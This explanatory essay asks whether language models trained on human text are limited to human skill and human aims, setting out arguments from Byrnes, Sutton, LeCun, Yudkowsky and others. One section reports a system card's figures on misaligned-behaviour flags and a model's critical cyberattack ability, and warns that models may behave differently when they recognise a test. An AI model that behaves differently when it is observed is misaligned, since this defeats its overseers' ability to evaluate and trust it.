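# Whether models trained to predict human text are limited to human ability and human intentions

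## What it means to train a model to predict human text

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude began as predictors of this kind, trained on enormous collections of human writing. Many people infer that such a model can at best equal the writers it learned from. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, rejects what it treats as a common argument, that the model can't be smarter than the smartest of those writers. Other people find the training reassuring because they think a system that learned by copying humans should end up with roughly human purposes. Both inferences are disputed, and both depend on what the training consists of.

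### Next-token prediction and its loss

Language models handle text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In next-token prediction, the training software gives the model the text so far, and the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across all the training text. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the example of the words "The food was", after which a model might put high probabilities on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". Since no single continuation is correct, a good predictor gives each token a probability that matches how often writers use it to continue the sentence.

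The penalty in this training is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits. If the model gave the true continuation a probability of one half, the penalty is one bit; at one quarter, it is two bits. The penalty grows without limit as the probability nears zero.

Suppose a speaker answers "yes" to 70 per cent of the questions she hears and "no" to the rest. A predictor that gives "yes" the probability *p* has an average loss of −(0.7 log₂ *p* + 0.3 log₂(1 − *p*)) bits per answer. Suppose also that the questions are invitations. Half fall on her days off, when she accepts 95 per cent, and half on working days, when she accepts 45 per cent, so she still accepts 70 per cent overall.

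| Predictor | Probability given to "yes" | Average loss per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| Knows how often she says "yes" | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| Is overconfident | 99% | 2.00 bits |
| Knows why her answers vary | 95% on days off, 45% on working days | 0.64 bits |

The overconfident predictor has the highest loss, even though the answer it rates most likely is usually right, because its loss on each "no" is more than six bits. Among predictors that ignore the day, the one whose probability matches her true rate has the lowest loss. Knowing her reasons lowers the loss further, and someone who could foresee every answer from her diary would have a loss close to zero.

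Two quantities add up to the loss. One is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor with exactly the right probabilities. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. The 0.88 bits in the table are pure entropy, and the even guesser's extra 0.12 bits are divergence. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states the same relation for whole documents:

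document length × next-token loss = entropy of the documents + divergence of the model from them

The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A model that assigns the right probability to every next token therefore also assigns the right probability to every essay, proof and conversation.

The lowest achievable loss depends on how much context the model has. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) shows that for a source with stable statistics, a well-trained model's uncertainty about the next token cannot rise as the context grows, and the lowest achievable loss per token settles at the source's entropy rate. For English, *The NLP Engine* (2015) cites a 1951 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, of at most 1.3 bits per character. Treating the 26 letters and the space as equally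 likely would give about 4.75 bits.

*When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful* (2026) points out that people's language depends on facts, events, intentions, goals and beliefs as well as on the words so far. Some of these never appear in the text, but when the text contains evidence of them, a model can predict the next word better by inferring them. For example, if a speaker mentioned a night shift earlier, the model can put a lower probability on her answering "yes" to an invitation for that evening. Without any hint of the shift in the text, the model stays uncertain about her answer.

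The training loss depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, not on how it computes them. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction without making them think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. As evidence, Alexander cites Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text. The researchers found that Claude represents positions as twisted curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates those curves to compare them. "It only predicts the next token" therefore accurately describes the training task, but not how simple or elaborate the resulting computation is.

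### From predictor to actor

A model's predictions become behaviour when a program uses them as output. The program picks the next token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a reply. A "yes" that the model predicted the speaker would say becomes an answer to whoever asked, and output sent to a computer's command line becomes an action.

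Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models on chess games from the online server Lichess, written as strings of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models learned to predict the next character. They received no representation of the board, no rules and no reward for winning. To make a model play, the researchers gave it the game so far and used its predicted continuation as its move.

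The output also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how the program draws each token. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, so a perfect predictor of the speaker produces "yes" 70 per cent of the time, as she does. At 0.5 it produces "yes" about 84 per cent of the time, at 0.2 almost 99 per cent, and near zero every time. Low-temperature output therefore no longer copies the source faithfully, and Zhang and colleagues proved that lowering the temperature can raise a model's skill under some conditions.

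Users of recent models often cannot change the temperature. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove temperature from their requests when reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off on GPT-6 Astra. Amazon Web Services' product page, *Claude Fable 5*, lists 1.0 as the only temperature that model accepts.

### Imitation, reward and the stages of training

Next-token prediction followed by sampling is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict a demonstrator's actions and then takes the actions it predicts. The demonstrators are all the people whose text is in the training data, and an exact imitator blends their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simplified setting where each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied any given example, and a model minimises its loss by matching the average of their behaviours. If one speaker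 says "yes" 90 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, a predictor that cannot tell them apart should assign "yes" a probability of 70 per cent, which matches neither speaker. Real text usually contains clues to who wrote it, and a good predictor uses them to give more weight to the people likely to have written it.

Reinforcement learning uses a different training signal. The model produces an output, a grader gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, whether or not any human ever behaved that way. Suppose a model starts as a perfect copy of the speaker and says "no" 30 per cent of the time. If the grader rewards "no", training moves the model towards always saying it. The starting point matters because the model must sometimes produce the rewarded behaviour for training to strengthen it.

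The reward can come from people who compare a model's answers or from a program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A proof checker, for example, accepts any valid proof, even one no human would have written.

Developers combine these methods in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, is next-token prediction over a huge body of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Everything after that is post-training, which usually includes reinforcement learning and more imitation, this time of chosen examples of good answers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

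The models deployed in 2026 have been through all of this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining, followed by post-training and fine-tuning to make the model an assistant with the values the company set for it. Anthropic also reports using reinforcement learning when post-training its Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning teaches the company's reasoning models to work through a long chain of thought before answering.

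The training text is also no longer all human. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text, some of which came from the earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Those models had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning, so a later model that predicts their text is imitating text shaped by reward as well as text written by people. A finished model's test score is not enough to tell which stage of training the ability came from.

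### What "bounded by humans" can mean

The phrase "bounded by humans" can refer to the training task, the trained model's skill, or the aims its behaviour serves. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about language models.

Performance on the training task is limited by the lowest loss any predictor could reach, which depends on the text and the visible context, not on how well people guess words. The speaker in the example might be unable to predict her own answers as well as the predictor with a loss of 0.64 bits. This leaves room for the claim in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a writer can take more ability than being one. But a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 would produce text with exactly the same statistics as its sources, so its output would look like more of the same human writing, however much ability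 the prediction required.

A real model never reaches that ideal. It has a limited number of weights, limited data and limited computation for each token. Its skill depends on these limits, its post-training and how a program samples from it. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a critic and a defender agreed that the lowest possible loss tells little about the loss a particular system could achieve. The defender claimed only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model has passed human level. Whether any model passes that level has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may differ between chess, mathematics and predicting a stranger's next remark.

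A model's aims are harder to infer. To predict that a speaker will accept an invitation because she wants to please a friend, a model needs some representation of that wish, but it does not need to have the wish itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the character the company wants the model to have, predicts that the model will think in human concepts by default because it learned from so much human writing. That prediction is about the model's concepts, and a model can use human concepts to reason about goals that no human has. Human goals would not guarantee good conduct either, because the training text includes the work of swindlers and propagandists, which an accurate imitator can continue.

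### Competence and intentions

The question of competence is whether a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it. The question of intentions is whether such a model acquires human purposes along with human skills, and whether this keeps it safe.

Whether a model is limited to human ability and whether it is limited to human intentions are separate questions. A model might play better chess than anyone in its training data while sharing their aim of winning under the rules. A model of ordinary ability might pursue an aim that it learned from a badly designed reward and that none of its demonstrators shared. Even a model strictly limited to human skill could do serious harm, since people of ordinary talent commit fraud and sabotage, and a program can run in thousands of copies. The two questions are connected in practice, because mistaken aims do more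 damage in a more capable system.

Developers already measure a model's ability and its alignment separately. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattack, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also judges Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The alignment result is less certain than the cyberattack result, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, and OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

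## The view that imitation stops near human level

The simplest argument that these models are limited to human ability is that people wrote the text they learn to predict. A model that fully captured those people, including their knowledge and mistakes, would already reach the lowest possible loss, so training could not reward it for any ability beyond theirs.

Suppose 60 per cent of the chess players who reach a certain position take a pawn, 30 per cent retreat and 10 per cent find a winning sacrifice. A predictor that gives the three moves those same probabilities has an average loss of 1.30 bits, the lowest possible. A predictor that gives the sacrifice 90 per cent and the other two moves 5 per cent each has an average loss of 3.90 bits, because most players miss the sacrifice. Further training would push its output towards the players' error rate.

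This argument still allows for a model considerably more capable than any one person. A model that learned from many people can combine a lawyer's knowledge with a chemist's, and sampling at a low temperature can remove some of the errors it would otherwise copy. A more careful version of the view therefore limits the claim to things that nobody in the human record has yet done.

### Observation turned into behaviour

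Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, bases his version of this view on how pretraining works. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes pretraining as a "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour. If the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in similar contexts, without the model needing a reason to do as the writer did.

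He argues that humans have no such mechanism. A listener's brain predicts sounds, while speaking requires commands to the larynx and mouth, and there is no simple translation from one to the other. Unlike a base model, people copy others only when something motivates them to. For example, someone may take up skateboarding after seeing a person they admire do it, and lose interest if someone they despise does it too.

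Random output almost never adds up to a working proof or a successful company. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) recognises two explanations that work in practice for how a capable system finds the rare outputs that do. One is imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled human would do and then does it. The other is consequentialism, in which the system searches for actions that bring about a wanted outcome, as planning programs and reinforcement learning agents do. Byrnes credits imitation with nearly all the ability of today's language models, but he doesn't expect it to take them far beyond the human-made data.

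Several commenters asked how he knew there were only two explanations. He answered that conventional programming can also do impressive things but would not lead to superintelligence, and that if another route existed, many people would already be working on it. That is a weak reason to think there are only two. One commenter pointed out that people also learn from many observations that surprise them, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of an outcome.

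Byrnes credits language models with deep and wide understanding, not just an ability to rearrange phrases. He accepts that they can go a small step beyond what people have done before, as human experts do, but he doubts that they can keep going. Humans, by contrast, have the same brain design as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, and they invented writing, science and industry over the generations without any training data about them to start from.

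### The sealed box

To test whether imitators could do the same, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, with a virtual environment to act in. No new human text can enter the box, so once it closes the models can learn only from their own activity. He thinks it is impossible for today's language models to make scientific and technological progress like humanity's under these conditions.

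The models would need somewhere to store their discoveries. They could keep textbooks on all the new subjects in the context window, which is the text a model can take in at once. Byrnes imagines a model trained before linear algebra existed. It would have to learn about matrices, bases, determinants, eigenvectors and dual spaces from its context window alone, and then answer difficult questions that combine them. He expects it to fail, because models struggle with many connected ideas that are not already represented in their weights. Learning centuries of new science this way would be far harder. This is an unproven prediction about how models will develop, and better ways of handling long contexts would weaken it.

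If the context window is not enough, the models' weights have to change, and something has to determine what they train on. A model is already the best possible predictor of its own output at temperature 1, so training on a large unfiltered sample of that output would teach it nothing. Training on output generated at a lower temperature can make its predictions less accurate. If a model of the speaker who says "yes" 70 per cent of the time repeatedly generates answers at temperature 0.5 and trains on them, its probability of "yes" rises to 84 per cent, then 97, then above 99, without any new evidence about her.

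The models therefore need a rule for choosing which new ideas to keep. One commenter suggested letting a model think for a long time, write up its best conclusions and train on those. Byrnes replied that some of the conclusions would be wrong. Training would make the model more confident in these mistakes, the next round of thinking would build on them, and after enough rounds the model would become less capable. He concludes that the models have to select theories, plans and techniques by whether they lead to good results. Over the centuries, the ideas selected would gradually replace what the models had learned from humans. On his account, the models in the box either fail to make lasting progress or end up with abilities that no longer come from imitation.

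Imitation might be able to supply the rule for deciding which ideas to keep. The human record contains referee reports, failed experiments and refutations of bad proofs, so a model that learns from it also learns how people make these decisions. Mathematicians made much of their progress by judging whether a proof was convincing, without testing it against the physical world. Byrnes replies that such judgement itself comes from trial and error. When a mathematician tries a proof strategy and it fails, he becomes less likely to use it on similar problems, which Byrnes regards as reinforcement learning in the brain. A model might still copy the resulting judgement without going through the same trial and error. The experiment then depends on how well the copied judgement works in fields that no human has seen, which Byrnes does not measure.

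### Joe today and Joe a month later

Another commenter objected that the sealed box shows a failure of the models, not of imitation. Humans invent things, so a full imitation of an inventor would too. If humans in the box would develop writing and the models would not, the models are poor imitations of humans.

Byrnes responded by distinguishing what a person can do from how the person learns to do it. He thinks language models are good at imitating both "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but bad at imitating the change from one to the other. If a thousand people kept diaries while studying the subject for a month, a model trained on those diaries would learn category theory, along with the usual misconceptions of beginners. In his view it would not learn the general process of making sense of something new, at least not well enough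 to invent a field that no one has written about.

He compares this to imitating AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. An imitator could learn to play like AlphaZero at each stage of its training without learning the procedure that improved AlphaZero's play from one stage to the next.

The commenter objected that if people have a process for inventing things, a model might learn it by imitating long enough records of people at work. Short periods of thinking and good notes might also be enough. The commenter suggested that competent adults who forgot everything after an hour could perhaps still invent a great deal by writing down their findings and improving their system of notes. Byrnes thought this was hopeless. He imagined a succession of people from a century before linear algebra, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the others. He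 argued that none of them would ever extend the subject, however many took part, because understanding the existing ideas well enough to add to them takes longer than an hour.

The commenter is right about perfect imitation, since a system that reproduced everything a scientist would do over forty years would also reproduce the scientist's discoveries. Byrnes makes a narrower claim about what networks learn from existing text, which mostly records what people concluded and not how their minds changed. Pretrained models do learn something within a context, since their predictions improve as the text provides more evidence. The disagreement is about how far this ability extends. A model's proof of a new theorem does not settle it, because Byrnes already accepts that models can take small steps beyond existing knowledge. He places the limit near the edge of what humanity knows, well above an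 ordinary person's ability.

### Human data and experience

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton reach a similar conclusion in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitating humans can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but argue that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. Silver led the development of AlphaZero, and Sutton helped found the field and received the 2024 Turing Award.

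They write that developers have used, or will soon have used, most of the human text that can still improve a strong model, and that progress from human data alone is slowing. They also argue that existing human data cannot contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie outside existing human knowledge.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience," David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that AI systems should learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing the results. The supply of this data grows, and its quality improves as the system does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people over many years. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach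 medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also find a ceiling in one kind of reinforcement learning, in which human experts judge an answer before anyone has tried it. A system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. Silver and Sutton call this ceiling "impenetrable", but do not use the word for imitation. They prefer rewards based on results. A system that suggests cake recipes, for example, would learn more from people who had eaten the cake than from an expert who had only read the recipe.

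"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses hypothetical models trained on the thought of earlier periods to show how imitation can preserve mistakes. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. If trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago, it might appeal to God, and if trained on reasoning from 300 years ago, it might use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results.

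The historical example is a good argument for observation, since reasoning about ancient texts would never reveal the behaviour of atoms. It is less persuasive as an argument against starting from human data, because the modern record describes the experimental method and thousands of its results. The point about new theorems is weaker still, because a theorem can be missing from the record even when all the methods needed to prove it are there. AlphaProof is clearer evidence for adding experience to imitation than for abandoning imitation, because its training began with human proofs.

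Learning from experience also has limits. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered games and simulations with precise rewards but did not extend to open-ended problems, and that human data gave language models their breadth. They also note that physical experiments take time. A drug trial, for example, cannot finish overnight, even if a very capable system designed the drug.

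Sutton has since become more critical of language models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Richard Sutton*, published in September 2025, and suggested that imitation gives a model a good starting point, because a pretrained model gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton disagreed. He said that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal that would make one response better than another. He argued that without a standard of what is right, a model has no prior knowledge to build on, because prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about some truth.

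Sutton's point about goals fits the pretraining loss, which in the chess example rewards matching the players' moves rather than winning. It does not fit post-training, in which a program can check answers and reward correct ones. Patel raised this objection, mentioning that models had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because working out what follows from given assumptions is like planning, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world from what happens in it. His claim that language models cannot predict events is harder to defend. Much text reports what happened after someone acted, and a model needs expectations about the world to predict such text well.

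Sutton's other reason for rejecting language models as a starting point comes from the history of AI. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods which scale with computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then add methods that scale, but that in practice this has always turned out badly because researchers become attached to the human knowledge. This generalisation about researchers does not imply a limit on what a pretrained network can learn.

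Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build AI that learns in real time, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). He and his co-founder Khurram Javed discussed their new company, Oak Lab, on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton said language models were both a success and a failure by the standard of his essay. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computing power, but the finite supply of human text eventually limits them. He called synthetic data, which developers generate to supplement that supply, "a big mistake". Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as bats do. To train it on synthetic data, people would first have to work out what data to generate, but it could learn from its own flights without waiting for them.

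Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a language model cannot really learn while people use it because its weights never change. A possible answer, from a comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical response to the earlier interview, is that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not. For instance, the system could keep notes, and developers could use its experience to train the next model. Byrnes and his commenters were debating whether that would be enough.

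At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Sutton said that transferring knowledge from people to machines had reached its limit and could not generate new knowledge, according to *强化学习之父* (Jin, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He instead wants an AI that works by itself over long periods, producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the useful ones, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. This resembles the selection rule in Byrnes's box. Sutton now has a commercial interest in this approach through the company he founded, although he held similar views long before founding it.

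### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a more mechanical argument in talks from 2023 onwards. It starts from the fact that a language model builds each answer on its own earlier tokens. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then:

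(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being correct. At 10,000 tokens the chance is less than one in 20,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

During pretraining, a model trained to imitate human text mostly continues text that people wrote, but when it runs, it continues text that it wrote itself. One mistake can put it in a situation unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

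Critics of the argument reject its assumptions. Many tokens are almost certain given the ones before them, so the risk of error lies in a much smaller number of tokens. There are usually many correct ways to continue an answer. Most importantly, models can notice and correct mistakes. Patel described a model that tries one approach to a mathematics problem, writes that the approach is wrong and starts again with another.

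If a model can recover from its errors, its chance of being on the right track does not shrink towards zero as the work gets longer. Suppose that at each step a model on the right track has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and a model on the wrong track has a 20 per cent chance of returning. In the long run, the model spends 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.20) of its time on the wrong track, which is less than 5 per cent.

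Models have since completed tasks long enough to count heavily against LeCun's formula. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. By early 2026 its estimate for the best models was about 14 hours, close to the limit of what its tests could measure, and models now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. If such a task required 100,000 tokens, LeCun's formula would allow a 50 per cent success rate only if the chance of a fatal error were about seven in a million per token. Models manage these tasks largely because they test and repair their work. Errors still make longer tasks harder, but producing text one token at a time does not make failure inevitable.

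These successes are weaker evidence of what imitation alone can do, because the models that complete day-long tasks have also had reinforcement learning, which strengthens habits such as checking an answer and changing a failed approach. They also get outside help in finding their mistakes. A coding model can run its program, read the error message and consult documentation that people wrote. The models in Byrnes's sealed box would have to develop their own checks for subjects that did not exist when the box closed, and keep those checks reliable for thousands of years.

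## The view that predicting people can take more ability than being one

The argument for a human ceiling rests on the assumption that predicting a text takes no more skill than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, rejected that assumption in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He uses "GPT", the name of OpenAI's models, for any language model trained to predict the next token. He asks readers to imagine guessing the next word of every text on the internet, and to consider whether that job could take more ability than the smartest person who wrote any of it has.

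Yudkowsky thinks models trained to predict human text are not limited to human ability, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. A writer can make up a word, copy a number from an instrument or report something she saw without predicting it first, but a model has to predict what she wrote from the earlier words alone.

### Products and hashes

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives a number, followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. Suppose someone writes a line by picking two four-digit primes at random and multiplying them. She only needs to know how to multiply, but a predictor given the product has to find the first prime, and there are 1,061 primes with four digits. If it can't factor, it can give each of them the same probability, for a loss of log₂ 1,061, or about 10 bits. If it can factor, it only has to guess which prime she wrote first,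 for a loss of 1 bit. Either way, it can then get the second prime by dividing.

A predictor's loss need not exceed ten bits, and a little arithmetic lowers it. For instance, a product near 90 million can only come from two primes above about 9,000, because if one were smaller, the other would need more than four digits. That leaves roughly 110 candidates, which reduces the loss to just under 7 bits. Training rewards each such improvement, up to and including the ability to factor, which the writer may not have.

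Training rewards factoring only if she writes the product before the primes. If the primes come first, even the best predictor has a loss of about 10 bits on each one, because she chose it at random, and any predictor that can multiply can then predict the product with no further loss. Ordinary writing often puts the result first, as when a newspaper names the winner of an election before explaining the victory.

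Larger primes make factoring more useful for prediction, but also harder. With 100-digit primes, a predictor that can't factor has a loss of about 324 bits on the first prime, while one that can factor still has a loss of 1 bit. Yudkowsky accepts that a GPT won't succeed with large primes. He offers the list as a counterexample to the claim that a predictor only needs to be as intelligent as the writer.

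Yudkowsky argues that it generally takes more intelligence to predict a particular example than to produce a realistic one, and he uses hashes to illustrate this. A hash function turns any text into a short, random-looking string of characters, and it is quick to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Someone can produce a realistic list of hashes, each followed by its original text, by writing the texts first and then computing the hashes. A model given someone else's hash would have to reverse the function to predict the text that follows. A commenter compared this to coin flips, since a simulated coin only has to come up heads half the time, while a prediction has to match the actual flip.

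These examples also show how a model can be worse than the writer at the writer's own task. To produce a new line for the list, a model has to print a product and then find its factors, whereas the person started with the factors. Only about one in 175 whole numbers in the relevant range is a product of two four-digit primes, so a model that can't recognise such products will usually print a number with no correct continuation.

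In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader thought the same would happen with hashes, and that a GPT would print a random-looking string followed by an unrelated text. The forger's method would give the model correct pairs, but training would not teach it. The hash in the training data always comes from a text that someone else chose, so hashing a text of its own would not help the model predict that hash.

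### Text that reports on the world

Few people write lists of primes, but much text reports what its writer observed. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the scientists learned by running an experiment. A news story describes a particular day's events, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A doctor writes that a patient became confused and began to shake on his third day in hospital, and that his blood ammonia level was "normal". The doctor took the word "normal" from a test result, but a model predicting the report has to estimate the result from the symptoms. If the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent and "normal"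 20 per cent, its loss on that word is 2.3 bits. Training then slightly strengthens the computations that favoured "normal". Yudkowsky and Soares expect many such adjustments to produce an understanding of medicine and, eventually, better diagnoses than most doctors make in some kinds of case.

AGI Friday adapts their idea to a new disease that no doctor understands. Doctors record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A simple model might predict "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To predict more accurately which patients will develop a fever, and when, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors who wrote the case histories did not have.

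This example is more persuasive than the list of primes, because medical records are common and each improvement in medical knowledge makes them a little easier to predict. But a model can learn the pattern only if the records contain it. If the fever depends on a gene that no report mentions, even a perfect predictor can only learn how often similar patients develop a fever. A human epidemiologist who studied the same records might also discover the pattern. So a model could know more than every doctor who wrote the records without knowing more than people could have worked out from them.

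Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, generalised the idea in a 2023 interview. According to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, he believes a model can predict tokens well only if it has grasped the reality that gave rise to them. Predicting them poorly doesn't require that understanding. Older programs predicted each word from the two or three words before it, and *If Anyone Builds It* gives a sample from one trained on Jane Austen, which soon stops making sense. Language models imitate Austen far better, so they must have learned more than which words tend to follow each other. The comparison doesn't show how much more they could learn.

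### The universe as the author

Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI alignment, made a more general version of the argument in 2022, after someone at a party suggested that language models couldn't exceed human intelligence because they learn from text written by humans. As Nardo reconstructed the reasoning, a model could predict the text perfectly by modelling the people who wrote it. Those people don't know the genome of the next pandemic virus or the proofs of the hardest theorems, so the model would never need to know them either.

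Nardo replied that what people write depends on everything they interact with. A perfect model of the text would therefore have to include the patients, experiments and machines that people write about. Nardo suggested imagining that the whole universe wrote the internet, with humans as only the part of the universe that touches the keyboard.

For example, the internet contains games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Even if a person typed out the moves, a model that played at Stockfish's level would predict them better than one that played like a human. Researchers have since trained chess models on the output of such programs. Nardo claimed only that the human authorship of the text doesn't rule out superhuman chess, not that a GPT could reach it.

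The Stockfish example shows that training data can contain superhuman performance, but not that a model can surpass its demonstrators, since Stockfish is one of them. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a pseudonymous researcher called janus, makes the stronger claim that the limit on what a model can learn from a set of examples is the structure of the world they jointly imply, which may go well beyond the best single example. This structure consists of facts about what follows from what, such as which patients develop a fever after a cough. A model that has learned these facts can apply them to situations absent from its training data, much as the laws of physics apply to arrangements of matter that have never existed.

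As evidence, janus cites the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict the actions in recorded attempts at a task. The records include how much reward was still to come at each step, so a user can ask for the actions that go with a high reward. Suppose the records are random walks through a town. One walk goes from the station to the square to the river, and another goes from the market to the square to the museum. A model asked for a short route from the station to the museum could join the first half of the first walk to the second half of the second, although nobody took that route. This depends on labels that show which walks ended well, and most text doesn't label its outcomes so clearly.

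Even a model that had learned all this structure might not display it. As janus points out, greater intelligence doesn't stop a predictor from predicting stupid behaviour. If a typical internet user would answer a question wrongly, the most accurate continuation is a wrong answer. A test can therefore underestimate a base model if the wording of its questions suggests an ordinary writer. Similarly, at temperature 1 a perfect predictor of chess players would make a winning sacrifice only as often as they do, even if it had calculated that the sacrifice was the best move.

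Conjecture also published janus's reasons why models might never approach the limit. Some of the necessary predictions could be too hard for current kinds of models to learn, even much larger ones. The training text and the context could also contain too little information, so that the loss would reach its minimum before the model became generally intelligent. In 2022, janus had not seen enough evidence for either possibility to stop worrying about how capable these models could become.

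### Slow writing and human mistakes

People often spend hours or days on a text, while a model predicts each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Yudkowsky's example is a rap battle that takes someone an hour to write. To predict it very well, a model would have to anticipate each rhyme in perhaps 200 steps of computation, his rough guess for GPT-4. The earlier lines help the model because they already contain much of the writer's work. But the writer might have chosen a word in the first line to fit a joke in the fourth, and a predictor that could anticipate the joke would have a lower loss on the first line.

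The limit of one pass per token matters less when a model produces its own text. Nardo distinguishes the network, which does a fixed amount of computation for each token, from the process of running it repeatedly on its own output. That process can do almost any computation, because the model can write down intermediate results and read them again. A model that can't factor a number in one pass could work through the possible divisors in writing. Pretraining on a list of products and primes would not teach it to do this, because the list doesn't include the intermediate steps.

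Yudkowsky also discusses what it takes to predict mistakes. A pupil who always forgets to carry when adding will write that 47 + 38 is 75. To predict this, a model has to detect her habit and work out the answer it produces. Being able to calculate the correct answer, 85, also helps, because her teacher may write that next. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can play all his errors, though she may not be prone to any of them herself.

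Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person who makes up random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". The speaker could have said any word, but a mind that had read everything he had ever posted online would have to know an enormous amount about him to give "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent. Yudkowsky says that GPTs were not at this level.

### Brains also predict

Yudkowsky went on to call it a "naked mathematical truth" that the GPT training task is harder than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, agreed that text prediction isn't limited to human ability but thought this comparison was a mistake. In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argued that human brains also face a prediction task of unlimited difficulty.

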